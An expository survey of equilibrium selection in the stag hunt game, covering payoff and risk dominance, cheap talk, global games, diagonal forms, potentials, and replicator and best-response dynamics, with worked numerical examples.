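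Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, report that Harsanyi and Selten knew it was hard to justify ranking payoff dominance above risk dominance. A common defence uses Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag, and since both know this, they can skip the conversation. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the problem was to explain how separate individuals would choose. They test intuition with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Declining costs nothing. The bet is a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.9, and they think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

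Payoff dominance is also harder to defend with three players. In an example from van Damme, a third player can end the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play. If she lets them play, one equilibrium gives all three players 2, and another gives the other two 3 each and her nothing. Agreeing on 2 each is better for everyone than stopping, but once she has let them play, the other two both gain by moving together to the equilibrium that gives them 3. If she foresees this, she will end the game and take 1. The example does not refute payoff dominance in the stag hunt, where no subgroup could do this, but it shows that the principle that players will move together to whatever is better for them is unreliable in general.

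### What a promise to hunt stag is worth

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in some stag hunts, talking cannot give players a reason to trust each other. His example has R = 9, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7, so a hunter must be seven-eighths sure that her partner will hunt stag before she does so herself.

Suppose she tells him that she will hunt stag. Whatever she plans to do, she is better off if he hunts stag. She gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag too, and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts hare. She would make the promise in either case, so he learns nothing from it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

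The argument holds only if T is above P. In the textbook version the two are equal, and a hare hunter has no reason to lie because her partner's choice does not affect her. If T is below P, she wants him to hunt hare as well, so a false promise to hunt stag would work against her. Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, calls a message self-committing if being believed gives the sender a reason to do what she said, and self-signalling if she wants to be believed only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing in every stag hunt, since R is above T, but it is self-signalling only to the left of the line T = 0 on the map.

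T is above P in all three example games, including the one where stag is risk-dominant. Charness reproduces a more extreme case from Blume, with R = 9, S = 6.9, T = 8 and P = 7. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 0.1 at the hare equilibrium, so stag is her better choice if she thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability above 1/11. Aumann's argument still applies, so a promise to hunt stag is uninformative, but the hunters hardly need it. The argument therefore does not by itself favour hare. It implies only that hunters who would not have trusted each other in silence have no new reason to do so after talking, and it does not settle what they would have done in silence.

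Discussing Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book, Harsanyi and Selten concluded that players will not reliably reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless, "from the very beginning, payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept" they use. Harsanyi later dropped this assumption. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) estimates how likely each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentives to use each strategy, and selects the most likely one. Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone. The argument does not require this, since players who already expected each other to hunt stag would not need the promise.

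Others doubted that promises are useless. Joseph Farrell had discussed Aumann's criticism in 1988 and thought its validity depended on whether the hunter decides what to hunt before or after she speaks. If she has already decided, her message is only an attempt to influence her partner, and Aumann is right. If she decides afterwards, she may reason that he will believe her, in which case hunting stag is her best reply and she keeps her promise. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible, and they suspect that it would work in Aumann's game. Charness points out that both positions are consistent, since ignoring promises and trusting them are each reasonable if both hunters do the same.

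Crawford objects that Aumann takes the players' beliefs as already fixed on one equilibrium, although the problem is their uncertainty about each other. He prefers a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Without messages, a level-1 player assumes that her partner chooses at random and picks the best reply, which is the risk-dominant action. A level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on, so everyone above level 0 hunts hare in Aumann's game. With messages, the model starts from senders who tell the truth, so a level-1 receiver believes what she hears and hunts stag when told "stag". A level-2 sender expects this, so she says "stag" and hunts it, because stag then gives her 9 and hare only 8. The model therefore predicts that players who reason at least two steps ahead can use messages to coordinate on stag, but this result relies on starting from honest senders,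 an assumption that Aumann's argument does not make.

Experiments give each side some support. Charness found that promises worked well when people wrote them before choosing, and much less well when they chose before writing. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found that agreements were fragile in a game with T above P.

### How a small doubt about the payoffs selects an equilibrium

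In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance without assuming that each player treats the other's choice as a coin flip. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player sees them with a small private error.

Van Damme works through an example with R = 4, S = 0, T = x + 1 and P = x. We can think of x as how plentiful the hares are. Beforehand, every value of x from −1 to 4 is equally likely. Each hunter makes her own estimate of x, with an error equally likely to be anywhere from −ε to ε. If x is between 0 and 3, the game is a stag hunt with a = 3 − x and b = x. Below 0, stag is better whatever the partner does, and above 3, hare is.

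Suppose a hunter's estimate is y and she thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability p. Her expected payoff is 4p from stag and p + y from hare, so she prefers stag if 3p is greater than y. If her estimate is above 3, she hunts hare even if she is sure her partner will hunt stag.

Now let ε be 0.1 and suppose she sees 2.9. The true x is at most 3, so she knows that both hunting stag would be an equilibrium if they could see x exactly. But her partner's estimate might be as high as 3.1. With probability 1/8 it is above 3, and then he hunts hare. So p is at most 7/8 and 3p is at most 2.625, which is less than 2.9, so she should hunt hare too.

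The same calculation rules out stag for all estimates down to about 2.86. Her partner can work this out too, so each knows that the other hunts hare at any estimate above 2.86. A second round of reasoning lowers the limit to about 2.74. When a hunter's estimate is right at the current limit, her partner's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so p is at most 1/2 and 3p is at most 1.5. She prefers hare as long as the limit is above 1.5, so the limit keeps falling until it reaches 1.5.

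The reasoning also works upward from low estimates. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 0 therefore thinks her partner is at least 50 per cent likely to hunt stag, so 3p is at least 1.5 and she hunts stag too. Repeating this step raises the limit below which hunters choose stag until it also reaches 1.5. The only remaining rule is to hunt stag if the estimate is below 1.5 and hare if it is above.

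At x = 1.5 both losses are 1.5, so the hunters choose the risk-dominant action on either side of this cut-off. Stag is payoff-dominant and hare is the maximin choice for every x between 0 and 3. The cut-off doesn't depend on ε, so it stays at 1.5 however small the errors are. Carlsson and van Damme prove the corresponding result for the textbook game, where the cut-off is a hare worth half a share of the stag. The general theorem in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* covers two-player, two-action games as the errors vanish, provided the players begin by considering a wide enough range of games, including some in which stag is always better and some in which hare is.

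At x = 2, the losses are 1 and 2, as in the hare-favouring example. Two hunters with ε = 0.01 can both see that stag would give them about 4 each and hare about 2. Each knows that the other sees this, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about fifty steps. The chain would continue forever if the payoffs were common knowledge. Here, it eventually reaches a hunter who thinks hares so plentiful that she would never hunt stag, and the possibility of such a hunter is enough to stop all the others from cooperating. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) generalises this argument. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever she believes the others will play their equilibrium actions with probability at least p, so both hunting stag is x*-dominant. The paper defines the belief potential of a pattern of private information as a measure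 of how far beliefs can spread through it, and shows that an equilibrium is the only one selected if its p is below that number.

Anyone who gives priority to payoff dominance will find this objection harder to answer than Aumann's. In the game with private errors, the hunters have no second equilibrium to agree on. Both would do better with a plan to hunt stag at every estimate below 3, but a hunter with an estimate of 2.9 would abandon it, then so would one with an estimate of 2.8, and so on. The remaining defence is to deny that the real situation is like this. Few people reason through fifty steps, though Crawford's level-1 player reaches the same action in one.

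The kind of uncertainty matters more, because the argument works only if the hunters make errors about something they share, such as the number of hares in the forest. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance ε of meeting an unusually good hare, worth more than a share of the stag. This is closer to Rousseau's story, in which a hare happens to run past one man. If an ordinary hare is worth h and a share of the stag is worth 1, it is an equilibrium for two hunters to hunt stag unless an unusually good hare turns up, as long as h is no more than 1 − ε. Skyrms's hare is worth three quarters of a share of the stag, so this holds for any ε up to one quarter. Always hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't select between the two. Van Damme and Carlsson think we can choose between the models only by looking at the particular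 situation.

Global games and risk dominance can also select different equilibria when there are more than two players. Suppose n hunters catch the stag only if all of them hunt it. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, stag is risk-dominant if (1 − h) raised to the power n − 1 is greater than h, while the global game selects stag if h is below 1/n. For two hunters, both limits on h are 1/2. For three they are 0.38 and 0.33, and for ten they are 0.18 and 0.10. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the analysis to games with more actions as well as more players, where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. It proves that vanishing errors still leave a single outcome in these games, but which one may depend on the shape of the errors.

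## The diagonal: equal losses and what payoff differences leave out

Risk dominance depends only on the deviation losses a and b, not on how far R is above P. The same is true of many models in which populations or individual learners change their behaviour step by step. One can identify these models by changing R − P in the payoff table while keeping both losses the same.

### A different constant for each column

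Adding the same constant to all four payoffs leaves R − P unchanged, but we can also add a different constant to each column of the table. Subtracting T from both payoffs in the first column, where the partner hunts stag, and S from both payoffs in the second, where the partner hunts hare, gives the diagonal form of the game.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **She hunts stag** | R − T = a | 0 |
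| **She hunts hare** | 0 | P − S = b |

Suppose a share x of the population hunts stag, and subtract any number t from the first column and any number s from the second. A stag hunter's average payoff falls by tx + s(1 − x). A hare hunter meets the same mix of partners, so her average payoff falls by the same amount. The difference between the two averages stays at

D(x) = ax − b(1 − x).

A hunter's best reply depends only on the sign of D, so it doesn't change either. Three standard rules for how behaviour develops also use D and nothing else from the payoff table:

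- Under the replicator equation, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)D(x).
- Under the best-response rule, a hunter who reconsiders chooses stag if D(x) is positive and hare if it is negative.
- Under the logit rule, she chooses stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D(x)/η)), where η measures how noisy her choice is.

All three therefore produce the same behaviour in the original game and in its diagonal form. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) proves the result for the replicator equation with any number of strategies. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) points out that the result also covers players who look at a small sample of others' choices and pick the best reply to it.

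In the hare-favouring example, with payoffs 5, 0, 4 and 2, subtracting 4 from the first column and 0 from the second leaves 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two stag hunters then get 1 each and two hare hunters get 2 each, so hunting hare together is now better for both players. The threshold is still 2/3, and a population that follows any of the three rules behaves the same way in both games. The fact that stag is better for everyone in the original game therefore cannot explain why a population ends up hunting stag.

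With a and b fixed, R − P can take any value, because we can choose any R and P and then set T = R − a and S = P − b. Every game in this table has losses of 1 and 2.

| R, S, T, P | Better outcome for both players |
|---|---|
| 102, 0, 101, 2 | stag, by 100 |
| 5, 0, 4, 2 | stag, by 3 |
| 0, −2, −1, 0 | neither |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | hare, by 1 |

The last two games are not stag hunts, since R is not above P. Requejo-Martínez uses the form in the third row, with zeros where the hunters match. This form also illustrates a theorem in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) that any game has a version with the same payoff differences in which the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Both equilibria in the third row give each player 0, and a mismatch gives each a negative payoff.

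The proof of invariance relies on stag hunters and hare hunters meeting the same mix of partners. That condition fails if stag hunters mostly meet each other, or if a hunter compares her result with that of a neighbour who met different people. Such cases can compare R directly with P, which is why some processes with rare mistakes, small populations or networks respond to payoff dominance.

### What partners do for each other

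Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, write that describing a game by its payoff differences preserves "all the strategic information of the game". This description omits the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the other players' choices, which *Decomposition of games* (2019) calls nonstrategic.

The hare-favouring example shows how much of stag's advantage can be of this kind. Averaged over her own two actions, a hunter gets (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 if her partner hunts stag and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 if he hunts hare, so his switch from hare to stag raises her payoff by 3.5. Averaged over his two actions, she gets 2.5 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so her own switch to stag lowers her payoff by 0.5. The two effects add up to R − P = 3.

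Each hunter would thus gain a good deal if the other switched to stag and lose a little if she switched herself. A rule that compares only the payoffs from her own two actions leaves out the larger effect. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2015) splits every symmetric two-action game into an average payoff, an effect of the player's own choice, an effect of her partner's choice, and a bonus for matching. The own-choice effect is proportional to a − b and the matching bonus to a + b.

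### Threshold and scale

The payoff difference D also splits into two factors:

D(x) = (a + b)(x − x*).

The threshold x* determines which action is better at a given x, and the scale a + b determines by how much. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction when classifying learning processes. For a symmetric game, its measures of "coordination" and "dominance" depend on a + b and a − b, respectively.

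The scale of the losses has no effect under the best-response rule, which uses only the sign of D. Under the replicator equation, it affects only the speed, so if both losses double, the population follows the same path in half the time.

Under the logit rule, the scale of the payoffs can determine whether the share of stag hunters rises or falls. Suppose η = 1 and 90 per cent of the population hunt stag. In the balanced example both losses are 1, so D is 0.8 and a hunter who reconsiders chooses stag with probability 0.69. This is below 0.9, so the share falls. If both losses are 4, the threshold is still one half, but D is 3.2 and the probability is 0.96, so the share rises. Dividing all payoffs by a positive constant therefore leaves the logit rule unchanged only if one divides η by the same constant, although Arigapudi and colleagues write that dividing the payoffs makes no difference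 to this rule either.

Games on the same line through the corner (1, 0) of the T–S plane share a threshold. If a simulation gives different results for them, the cause may be the scale of the losses or the advantage of all stag over all hare. Raising R and T by the same amount separates the two. For example, changing the hare-favouring payoffs from 5, 0, 4, 2 to 9, 0, 8, 2 keeps the losses at 1 and 2 but raises R − P from 3 to 7. Any change in behaviour must then come from something other than the losses.

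### The line where the losses are equal

The losses are equal when R − T = P − S. With R = 1 and P = 0, this becomes 1 − T = −S, or T − S = 1, which is a diagonal of the usual square. Each loss equals R − P at the lower end of the diagonal and shrinks towards zero at the upper end, near the balanced example.

"Diagonal" is a natural name for this line, but the word has two other uses in the same literature. The diagonal form of a game is named after the main diagonal of the payoff table, which consists of the outcomes in which the players match. Every stag hunt has a diagonal form, whether or not its losses are equal. In models with two separate populations, where a share p of one and a share q of the other hunt stag, the diagonal is the line p = q. Two populations that follow the same rule and start on that line stay on it, so the one-population model describes movement along it. Away from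 the line, the basins of attraction are areas instead of intervals.

Stag hunts with a = b have a symmetry that other stag hunts lack. Swapping the names of the two actions changes the payoffs R, S, T, P to P, T, S, R and so exchanges the losses a and b. If a and b are equal, the swap leaves every payoff difference unchanged. In the balanced example, D(x) is 2x − 1, so stag's lead when 70 per cent hunt stag equals hare's lead when 30 per cent do.

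The payoffs themselves do not have this symmetry. The swap turns 6, 0, 5, 1 into 1, 5, 0, 6, and the hunters still get 6 each when both hunt stag and 1 each when both hunt hare.

### A landscape with two peaks

A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only she changes her action. Szabó and Borsos show that every symmetric two-action game has one. In a stag hunt, we can set it to 0 when both players hunt hare. If one switches to stag, she loses b and the potential falls to −b. If the other then follows, he gains a and the potential rises to a − b. The potential is therefore higher at the stag equilibrium than at the hare equilibrium when a is larger than b, and lower when b is larger.

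For a large population, the corresponding function is

V(x) = ax²/2 + b(1 − x)²/2.

The slope of V at x is ax − b(1 − x), which is D(x). V therefore rises whenever x changes under the replicator equation. V is lowest at x* and has a peak at each end, with height b/2 when everyone hunts hare and a/2 when everyone hunts stag. The peaks are equally high only if a = b.

| Example | V at all hare | V at x* | V at all stag | Payoff at all hare, at all stag |
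|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2, 5 |
| Balanced | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1, 6 |
| Stag-favouring | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/2 | 1, 5 |

The heights of the two peaks reproduce both derivations of risk dominance. The height of the stag peak minus that of the hare peak is (a − b)/2, which is also the expected payoff from stag minus that from hare when a hunter's partner chooses by tossing a coin. The stag peak is a²/(2(a + b)) above the bottom of the valley, and the hare peak is b²/(2(a + b)) above it. The ratio of these two heights is a² to b², the same as the ratio of Harsanyi and Selten's products of losses.

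V can rise while the hunters become worse off, because it tracks the average payoff in the diagonal form rather than in the game they are playing. The diagonal form's average payoff is ax² + b(1 − x)², which is twice V. In the actual hare-favouring game, the average payoff is 3x² + 2. If 60 per cent hunt stag at the start, the population moves to all hare, V rises from 0.34 to 1, and the actual average payoff falls from 3.08 to 2.

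In the two-player diagonal form, both players always get the same payoff, so it is a game of common interest and the shared payoff is a potential. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses this to study the stag hunt under the replicator equation, replacing the stag hunt with a coordination game that has the same trajectories.

### Equal losses as a test case

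When a and b differ, one equilibrium has the larger deviation loss, and it can be hard to tell whether a population reached that equilibrium because of the larger loss or for some other reason. When a = b, the losses favour neither equilibrium. If a process depends only on payoff differences and treats the two actions alike, and it leads from a starting share x of stag hunters to all stag, it must lead from 1 − x to all hare, because swapping the actions' names changes nothing else that affects it. If chance plays a part, a population that starts evenly divided must be equally likely to reach either equilibrium. A process that favours one equilibrium from an even start must therefore either respond to more than payoff differences or treat the two actions differently.

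Szabó and Borsos describe a process with no built-in bias toward either action, in which players on a square grid each play with their four neighbours. From time to time, one player switches if that would raise her payoff given what her neighbours are currently doing. When a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, a large grid that starts as an even random mixture ends with everyone hunting hare. When both losses are 0.5, it freezes into patches of stag hunters and patches of hare hunters. The difference comes from players with two neighbours of each kind, who do slightly better with hare in the first case but are indifferent in the second, and so don't switch. If indifferent players may switch too, the patches grow until one action takes over.

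In *Equilibrium Selection*, Hofbauer considers a continuous version in which players spread along a line, interact locally under the replicator equation and migrate at random. Where a region of stag hunters meets a region of hare hunters, the action with the larger loss advances, and if the losses are equal, the border does not move.

On the diagonal, the rule for breaking ties can determine which action takes over. Suppose each new player observes two others and chooses the best reply to what she saw. If she saw one stag hunter and one hare hunter, the two actions are tied. Arigapudi and colleagues resolve ties in favour of the first action, for simplicity. If that action is stag, a new player hunts stag unless both people she observed hunt hare, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)², where x is the share of stag hunters. This is above x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so even a few stag hunters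 are enough to take the population to all stag. If ties go to hare, the probability is x² and the population goes to all hare. If tied players toss a coin, the probability is x and the share of stag hunters doesn't change.

Sampling can also bias the payoffs hunters receive. Hauert and Miękisz study a textbook stag hunt in which each player interacts with k randomly drawn partners, and find that stag's basin of attraction disappears when k(1 − h) is at most 1. At h = 1/2, where the losses are equal, all hare is therefore the only stable state when each player has one or two partners.

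Attitudes to risk can also tilt the game toward hare. In the balanced game, the threshold that Mohammadi and colleagues derive rises from 0.50 to 0.99 when players are sufficiently risk-averse (β = −1). Applying their formula to the diagonal form, with payoffs of 1, 0, 0 and 1, gives a threshold of 0.50 for every β. The tilt in the balanced game therefore comes from its payoff levels. When the players' choices differ, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 5, whereas both get 0 in the diagonal form.

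A process that favours neither action when losses are equal can still behave unexpectedly when they are unequal. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, study an agent who plans against another by updating beliefs about what both will do. In one version of the model, an action's score is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the logarithm of the probability of the partner's corresponding action. Constants added to a column still cancel, and stag's lead over hare becomes a ln x − b ln(1 − x). With equal losses, the threshold is one half, as under the ordinary replicator equation. With payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 3, the losses are 2 and 3, and the threshold is 43 per cent instead of 60. If both agents start with the same beliefs, stag then has the larger basin although hare is risk-dominant. The same reversal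 happens in every stag hunt with unequal losses, because logarithms of probabilities are negative and a higher payoff against an unlikely action therefore lowers the score.

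## Large populations that follow success

In a very large population, the luck of individual hunters averages out, and the share of stag hunters follows a path that depends only on where it starts. If all hunters belong to one population and choose between two actions, all rules that spread the action with the higher payoff lead to the same outcome from a given start. When the hunters come from two populations or have more than two actions, different rules can lead to different outcomes from the same start.

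### The replicator equation for the stag hunt

Suppose hunters leave offspring at a rate equal to their payoff, and the offspring hunt as their parents did. The whole population then grows at the average payoff, so the share of stag hunters grows at the difference between their payoff and the average. The average is x times a stag hunter's payoff plus 1 − x times a hare hunter's. Subtracting it from a stag hunter's payoff leaves (1 − x)D(x), where D(x) = (a + b)x − b is stag's lead over hare. Multiplying this growth rate by x gives the change in the share itself:

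x′ = x(1 − x)[(a + b)x − b].

Copying produces the same paths without births or deaths. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) describes a model in which a player occasionally observes a random member of the population and copies her with a probability that rises linearly with her payoff. The factor x(1 − x) is the chance that the observer hunts hare and the player she observes hunts stag, which equals the chance of the reverse. It is small when nearly everyone hunts the same thing, because players then rarely observe someone who hunts differently.

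The share stays constant at x = 0, x = 1 and x = x*. Near 0 the equation is approximately x′ = −bx, so a few stag hunters among hare hunters die out at rate b. Near 1, a few hare hunters among stag hunters die out at rate a. Near x*, any gap between x and x* grows at rate ab/(a + b). The equilibria at 0 and 1 are therefore stable, and the mixed equilibrium at x* is unstable.

The equation also has an exact solution for the time t at which the population reaches a given share:

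t = (1/a) ln(|x − x*| / (1 − x)) + (1/b) ln(|x − x*| / x) + constant.

The table shows six paths calculated with it, each starting ten percentage points above or below the threshold. In one unit of time, a constant payoff lead of 1 for stag hunters multiplies the ratio of stag hunters to hare hunters by e, about 2.7.

| Example | Stag hunters at start | Outcome | Time until 90% hunt the same thing | Time until 99% do |
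|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring | 77% | all stag | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Hare-favouring | 57% | all hare | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Balanced | 60% | all stag | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Balanced | 40% | all hare | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Stag-favouring | 35% | all stag | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Stag-favouring | 15% | all hare | 0.9 | 3.8 |

The balanced game is the slowest because its losses are the smallest. When a strategy has nearly died out, the speed of its decline depends mostly on how much a lone player of that strategy loses. In the stag-favouring game, a lone hare hunter loses 3 and a lone stag hunter loses 1, so hare hunters fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent of the population in 0.8 units of time, while the same fall takes stag hunters 2.9.

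### Switching to the best reply

Under best-response dynamics, hunters reconsider at a constant rate, and those who do switch to whichever action currently pays more. The share of stag hunters, x, changes at the rate 1 − x when x is above x*, and at the rate −x when it is below. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, prove that this rule and the replicator equation always move the population in the same direction in symmetric two-action games, so they have the same basins of attraction and differ only in speed.

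The replicator equation and best-response dynamics differ most in speed near the threshold. Under the replicator equation, a population in the balanced game takes 6.4 units of time to go from 60 per cent stag hunters to 99 per cent. Starting from 50.1 per cent, it takes 15.6 units, because the two actions have almost the same payoff and players have little reason to copy each other. Under best-response dynamics, the rate of switching does not depend on the size of the payoff difference, and the same two changes take 3.7 and 3.9 of that rule's own time units.

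### Two populations

Now suppose the hunters come from two separate groups, and each hunter's partner is always from the other group. A share p of the first population and a share q of the second hunt stag. Each population's payoffs depend on the other's share, so the replicator equations are

p′ = p(1 − p)[(a + b)q − b]

q′ = q(1 − q)[(a + b)p − b].

The same equations describe two individuals who each adjust their own probability of hunting stag. If p = q, both equations reduce to the one-population equation.

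When p and q differ, we need to know which pairs of starting shares lead to stag. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in q on the other gives

[a/(1 − p) − b/p] dp = [a/(1 − q) − b/q] dq.

Let H(p) = b ln p + a ln(1 − p). Integrating both sides shows that H(p) − H(q) stays constant as the two populations evolve.

This conserved quantity gives the border between the basins. Populations that start on the border end at the mixed equilibrium, where p and q both equal x*. H(p) − H(q) is zero there, so it is zero along the whole border. The line p = q also satisfies H(p) = H(q), but populations on it move away from the mixed equilibrium. The border is the other solution, a curve that falls from (0, 1) through (x*, x*) to (1, 0).

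In the hare-favouring example, where a = 1 and b = 2, the condition H(p) = H(q) becomes p²(1 − p) = q²(1 − q). Dividing out the solution p = q leaves p + q = p² + pq + q², and solving for q gives

q = ½[1 − p + √((1 − p)(1 + 3p))].

If half of the first population hunts stag, more than 81 per cent of the second must do so for both to end up hunting stag. If 90 per cent of the first does, 36 per cent of the second is enough.

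Panageas and Piliouras derived this curve in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* and integrated it to find the exact area below it. Hare's basin covers (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.7364, of the square of possible starting shares, and stag's covers the remaining 0.2636. In a single population, hare's basin covers 2/3 of the line.

Hare gains because the average of two independently drawn shares is usually closer to one half than a single share is, and one half lies in hare's basin. If only the average of p and q mattered, hare's basin would cover 7/9 of the square. It covers somewhat less because the curve bends, which lets populations with unequal shares reach stag from an average slightly below 2/3.

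When a = b, the condition H(p) = H(q) simplifies to p(1 − p) = q(1 − q), or (p − q)(1 − p − q) = 0. The border is then the straight line p + q = 1, and each basin covers half the square. In the balanced example, two populations of equal size therefore end up hunting stag whenever they have more stag hunters than hare hunters in total.

### A rule can matter with only two actions

With two populations, best-response dynamics no longer have the same basins as the replicator equation. Suppose p is below x* and q is above it. The first population's best reply is stag and the second's is hare, so p rises while q falls, and whichever reaches x* first decides the outcome. Under best-response dynamics, p approaches 1 and q approaches 0 at the same exponential rate. They reach x* together if

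q(1 − x*) = (1 − p)x*,

which is a straight line. Swapping p and q gives the border for the opposite case. The areas follow from elementary geometry, and integrating the replicator border for the stag-favouring game completes the comparison.

| Share of starting points that lead to all hare | One population, either rule | Two populations, replicator | Two populations, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
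| Hare-favouring | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stag-favouring | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

For example, suppose that half of the first population (p = 1/2) and 90 per cent of the second (q = 0.9) start out hunting stag in the hare-favouring game. Under the replicator equation, the second population abandons stag slowly because it contains few hare hunters to copy. This lets p rise above 2/3 before q falls below it, and both populations end at all stag. Under best-response dynamics, players switch without needing anyone to copy, so the second population abandons stag faster. Here q falls below 2/3 before p reaches it, and both populations end at all hare.

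The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin under both rules. The sizes of the basins depend on how the hunters learn, except on the diagonal, where each is always one half.

### What the basins imply for the hunters' payoffs

Panageas and Piliouras use basin sizes to measure how well a population does on average. Their *average price of anarchy* is the best possible total payoff divided by the average total payoff populations reach from a random start. For two-action games with 1 and w on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, they prove that the ratio's maximum is between 1.15 and 1.21. The lower figure comes from the game with w = 2, which is the diagonal form of the hare-favouring example.

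Two games with the same dynamics can have different prices of anarchy, so a low value for the diagonal form is no evidence of a low one for the stag hunt itself. In the diagonal form, most starting points lead to hare, which is the better outcome. In the actual hare-favouring game most still do, but stag gives each hunter 5 and hare gives 2, so the average result is 0.2636 × 5 + 0.7364 × 2, or about 2.79. The ratio of the best result to this average is about 1.79. Raising R and T by the same amount leaves the basins unchanged but moves the ratio up towards 3.8.

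Panageas and Piliouras also study one player who plays with several partners at once. In this game the mixed equilibria form a continuous set, because only the partners' average probability of hunting stag matters to the central player. They derive one conserved quantity for each partner, and these quantities are enough to determine where any starting point leads without simulating its path.

### When one side has more at stake

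If the two populations have different losses, unlike in the cases so far, three ways of choosing an equilibrium can give different answers: risk dominance, the size of the basins, and the path that starts at the centre of the square, where both populations are evenly divided. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015) compare them in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*.

*Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012), which contains an earlier version of the analysis, includes an example that translates into the following stag hunt. The first population hunts stag only if more than 60 per cent of the second do, and the second hunts stag only if more than 30 per cent of the first do. If the losses are a = 4 and b = 6 for the first population and 3.5 and 1.5 for the second, the products of the losses are 14 for stag and 9 for hare, so stag is risk-dominant.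 Stag also has the larger basin, and the path from the centre leads to it.

If the second population's payoffs are divided by five, its losses become 0.7 and 0.3. Stag is still risk-dominant, since its product of losses is 2.8 and hare's is 1.8. But the path from the centre now leads to hare, and hare has the larger basin. The second population at first moves towards stag, but slowly, because its payoff differences are small. Its share of stag hunters stays near one half, below the 60 per cent at which stag does better in the first population. The first population therefore moves towards hare, and once its share of stag hunters falls below 30 per cent, the second does too.

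For the path from the centre, each population's influence depends on its stakes and on how far its threshold is from one half. Zhang's formula amounts to calculating

(a + b)[ln 2 + x* ln x* + (1 − x*) ln(1 − x*)]

for each population. If the two populations favour different equilibria, the path goes to the one favoured by the population with the larger number. In the first version of the example, the numbers are 0.20 for the first population and 0.41 for the second. After the division, the second population's number is 0.08. The path changes direction when the second population's stakes are roughly a quarter of the first's.

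Zhang and Hofbauer prove that an equilibrium selected by both risk dominance and the path from the centre also has the larger basin, so the equilibrium with the larger basin always meets at least one of the other two criteria. All three criteria agree if a + b is the same for both populations, or if both thresholds are on the same side of one half. When risk dominance and the path from the centre disagree, Zhang's simulations suggest that the path usually leads to the equilibrium with the larger basin.

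The disagreement arises because changing the units of either player's payoffs affects the replicator equation but not risk dominance. In the replicator equation, those units set how fast that player's population changes, so they can affect which population reaches a threshold first. Anyone who applies risk dominance to two evolving populations therefore has to say what a unit of payoff means in each.

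The same issue arises when the two populations are spread along a line and migrate. Hofbauer shows that a region of stag hunters advances against hare hunters whenever both thresholds are below one half, regardless of the stakes. If the thresholds are on opposite sides of one half, the ratio of the stakes can determine which region advances.

### Testing a starting point without simulating it

In *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, Hirota (2026) turns the conserved quantity into a test that also extends to games with more actions. For two populations in a stag hunt, the test uses the function H to compare how far each is from the threshold. Since H is highest at x*, the differences H(x*) − H(p) and H(x*) − H(q) are never negative. Each difference gets a plus sign if its population is above the threshold and a minus sign if it is below,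 and E is the sum of the two signed differences. If E is positive, both populations end up hunting stag, and if it is negative, both end up hunting hare. If E is zero, they approach the mixed equilibrium.

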